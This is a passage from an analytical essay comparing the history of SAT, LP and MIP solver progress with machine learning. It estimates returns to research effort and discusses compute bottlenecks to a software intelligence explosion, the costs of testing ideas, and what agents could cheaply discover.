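|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years | 4.2 |
| 19% less time per year (Grace's 189 problems) | 2.5 |
| 20 times faster over 16 years | 2.3 |
| 10% less time per year (Grace's conclusion) | 1.3 |

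All four values are above 1, the lowest only slightly. None fully includes the problems that went from impossible to solvable, and including them all could justify a higher figure.

The choice of solver and period matters just as much. The paper uses Koch and colleagues' ninefold speedup for LP, which gives a simple estimate of 1.5. Their 50-fold speedup for MIP would raise the estimate to 2.7 if the number of MIP researchers had grown at the same rate. Bixby's 3,300-fold speedup for LP between 1988 and 2004 would give about 7 on the same assumption. In Bixby's view, LP algorithms then stopped improving, which would give roughly zero for later years.

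Counting authors is also a poor way to measure the effort behind solvers. Much of the progress in MIP came from small teams at companies, while many people who publish on satisfiability never work on a solver. The formula also links each year's progress to that year's effort, but the tenfold speedup in CPLEX 6.5 came largely from research done over the previous thirty years. An estimate that includes this speedup but leaves out the earlier research will be too high.

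Computer chess has much better data. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran. They estimated $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4. The SAT and LP estimates are fairly close to those from simple division, perhaps because one average rate isn't enough to reveal a similar error. Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight.

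### Can AI speed up its own research with fixed computing power?

These estimates bear on the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research without more computers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill extend the method to language models. When they measure effort by the number of papers, the median $r$ is again above 1. But they argue that paper counts miss work in neighbouring fields. For example, work in computer vision inspired the Transformer's residual connections.

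They also measured research effort using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and training efficiency about 3-fold. They estimate that compute should get about two thirds of the weight, because that is roughly its share of research spending. With those weights, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts $r$ just below 1.

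That figure still assumes that compute can grow along with the number of researchers. If compute is fixed, only the researchers' share of the input, one third, can grow, so the relevant $r$ is three times smaller. According to Ho and Whitfill, this brings all their estimates below 1. The same correction would reduce the SAT median from 3.54 to about 1.2, though the two-thirds weight on compute comes from AI companies and may not apply to SAT research.

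Compute could be an even tighter limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a version of the objection in which extra researchers can never fully make up for missing experiments. Let $K$ be compute and $L$ be research labour, both equal to 1 today. With equal weights, the formula for total effort is

$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{-0.2}+\tfrac12L^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}.$$

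If $K$ stays at 1 and $L$ becomes infinite, the second term disappears and $F$ reaches $2^5=32$. Unlimited AI researchers would therefore speed up progress by at most about 30 times. The exponent of −0.2 is an assumption, and the article quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for how far insight can replace experiments.

The SATLUTION project, which used agents to improve SAT solvers, gives a little evidence about how research costs divide between thinking and experiments. Its test runs cost about five to seven times as much as its language models. So even in a field where experiments are cheap, running them made up most of the cost once language models did much of the thinking, not counting the time of the people who helped.

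The history of solvers also suggests that software progress can depend on hardware both to run better algorithms and to find them. Modern SAT solvers more than doubled the number of problems solved on a computer from 1999, so most of their gains didn't need new hardware to run. But developers may have needed newer hardware to find those gains. Bixby's comparison of CPLEX versions allowed 30,000 seconds for each of 1,892 models, so testing one version could take up to 1.8 years of processor time. On a computer from 1991, which Bixby estimated to be 2,000 times slower, the same test could take 3,600 years.

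Ho and Whitfill raise further problems with the formula itself. Economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It also treats smarter AI as equivalent to more AI, although unlimited copies of an old model like GPT-2 would be of little use. They would prefer experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and seeing how much each group discovers.

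They also propose an experiment to measure how much progress comes from better data, because a large share would make them less confident in a software explosion. In later work on small models, Patel and Han estimated the share at roughly two thirds. Solvers don't learn from training data, so their record can't be used to estimate this share.

### Where solvers and machine learning are alike

In both fields, some gains grow with scale. Almost every major solver technique seems to help more on harder problems, though some of this effect may come from how researchers choose the hard problems. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that switching from LSTMs to Transformers also helped more at larger scales, while most other changes to the network helped by about the same factor at every scale. They cite a study by Droppo and Elibol that found a similar advantage for Transformers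 in speech modelling, but also two studies in which changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affected how performance scaled.

Techniques interact in both fields. The combined effect of CPLEX's cuts is larger than the product of their separate effects, while the combined effect of the changes to language models is smaller. A search that tests one change at a time may miss changes that help only in combination. When techniques can replace each other, the search will find useful changes, but each new one will add less.

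Totals also depend on the baseline in both fields. For solvers, the main difficulty is deciding how to count problems that the old version couldn't finish, and for machine learning it is choosing which older network to compare with. Either ambiguity carries over directly into $r$.

Chaff and the Transformer were both large steps followed by refinement, and chess engines have followed a similar pattern. Stockfish improved gradually for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Grace found fairly smooth progress in most fields over periods of several years, but some versions of MIP solvers brought more than five times as much progress as others.

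Some advances also make a previously impossible task easy. Grace reproduces solving times that João Marques-Silva collected for several historical SAT solvers. POSIT, GRASP and Chaff could not solve one problem, w08_15, within 1,800 seconds, but MiniSat solved it in 99 seconds. None of the solvers in the comparison, including one from 2008, solved another problem, c6288. Results like these don't give a finite speedup.

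Reinforcement learning can have a similar threshold, since it needs some early successes to build on. If better pretraining raises the success rate from zero to 1 percent, the improvement can't be expressed as a factor by which it reduced compute. For pretraining itself, researchers usually calculate a finite factor by extending the older method's scaling curve, which assumes that the method would keep improving at scales where nobody has tried it.

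### Exact answers and many-sided quality

Every correct version of a solver gives the same optimal value or yes-or-no answer, so developers have good reason to keep any change that makes it faster on a broad set of problems. This makes solver development easy to divide into small tasks, because someone can improve a branching rule without judging the whole program.

A change to a language model might improve its coding but make its writing worse, or lower its pretraining loss without helping it with long tasks. Grace warns that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate progress on the less well-defined qualities people care about. Machine learning work is therefore harder to divide into small, separate tasks, because someone has to decide whether a local improvement is good for the whole model.

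Forecasts can hide this difference. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), for example, lets users choose the returns to software research, but its developers acknowledge that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and doesn't capture how improvements vary with scale. Solver progress isn't entirely one-dimensional either, since a new version can be faster on average but slower on a particular user's problems.

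Developers can make parts of machine learning more like solver work by fixing the target, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. But someone still has to check whether a faster way to reach that target is useful for anything else.

### What it costs to test an idea

A full SAT Competition test has 400 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, so it takes at most 556 processor-hours and costs no more than about $83 at the prices in the SATLUTION paper. With enough machines, the test can finish in an hour or two. Because each problem gives a separate result, one test also shows which kinds of problem a change helps and which it harms.

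A small training test can be even cheaper. An 86-second speedrun on eight processors costs about 50 cents at $2.50 per processor per hour. Repeating it 40 times, as METR did to rule out luck, costs about $20.

If a processor performs $4\times10^{14}$ FLOPs a second, a training run of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, typical of notable models in 2023, would cost about $23,000. A run a thousand times larger would cost $23 million, and repeating it 40 times would cost about $900 million. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an idea works at the scale of the leading models takes enough compute to train one, which very few organisations have.

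AI research may not divide into small tasks as easily as solver development does. Probably the strongest reason is that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate, as Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports. If that is generally true, an agent that tests thousands of changes on small models will mostly find the less important ones.

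The usual reply is that researchers can test an idea at several small scales and extrapolate the trend to larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small networks, and their estimate of the Transformer's advantage at 2017 levels of compute was close to an earlier estimate based on historical models. Researchers also used the Muon optimiser first in small training speedruns and later in much larger models.

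But the same approach has failed on an important question, how to balance model size and data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues based their rule on small models, and it wasted compute in larger runs. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced the error to the small sizes, some parameters left out of the calculation, and a warm-up period that didn't change with the length of training. An experimenter who repeated these mistakes in every small run would have seen a clean trend and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

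Solver developers face a milder version of this problem. Clause learning can look useless on small formulas but become essential on large ones, so a test set of easy problems would mislead them too. They can usually test on larger problems without spending millions of dollars, but not on problems that would take years to solve.

### Switching a technique off

Developers can turn many solver techniques on and off in one program, and users can do the same if one doesn't suit their problem. This encourages small additions, because a bad one is easy to find and remove.

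Unlike solver features, training choices can't be switched off in a finished model. Nobody can remove the optimiser or half the training data from GPT-4, because both have affected all of its parameters. To measure their effect, researchers have to train another model with a different optimiser or less data. This makes it harder to tell how much each change helped and more expensive to correct a mistake, so developers have a reason to add only changes they already trust.

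The contrast has exceptions. Researchers can retrain small models with one change at a time, and they can vary some features of a finished model, such as how long it reasons before answering. Solvers also have parts that nobody can simply turn off, such as the LP code in a MIP solver. And as the agent-written SAT solvers showed, even when tests are small and take little compute, it can be hard to tell what each part of the resulting solver contributes.

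### Decades of unused theory

When there is a backlog of unused theory, as there was before CPLEX 6.5, the work tends to divide into small, separable tasks, because researchers have already described each technique and developers only have to implement it, test it and make it work with the rest. The backlog also means that part of the solver record shows how fast people can adopt old ideas, which may be much faster than they can find new ones.

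If machine learning adopts ideas soon after publication, it has less of this easy work left to do. But it has had backlogs too. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, described the method behind AlexNet's victory as "my good old convolutional net". He credited the result to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying tricks.

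Gomory cuts became useful only after LP codes improved, and convolutional networks only after processors got faster and more data became available. Today's machine-learning literature may contain more old ideas like these, and agents that can implement and test them cheaply would be well placed to find them. But an idea that needs a very large model to work will look like a failure in a small, cheap test, just as Gomory's cuts did on the computers of 1960.
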